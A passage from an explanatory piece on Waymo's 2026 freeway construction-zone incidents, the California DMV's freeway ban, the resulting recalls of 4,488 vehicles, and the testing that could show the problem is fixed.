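The second contradiction came 19 weeks later. Three cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), and the next day a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the recent construction-zone entries involved no injuries or collisions.

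California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, because they kept entering places where people were working. This reason is closer to Koopman's constraints than to a judgement of average safety, since Waymo's overall crash record remained much better than that of human drivers. Although the order covered only California, Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. That was consistent, because if evidence from one state undermines a claim about the software, the claim is also in doubt wherever else the company relies on it.

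Later in November, Waymo issued two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned cars entering closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed them by hand. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that the closed-lane filing listed 11 such entries and did not yet include a final remedy.

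The ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates to the department that it has corrected the problem. To do that, the company needs evidence about the particular claim that failed. It could test the car at freeway speed in staged closures with many arrangements of cones and signs, and place an obstacle in the open lane so that the car has to choose between braking and driving into the closed one. More miles on city streets would not be enough, and neither would a few months on freeways without an incident, since the June software also went 19 weeks before the entries that led to the ban.
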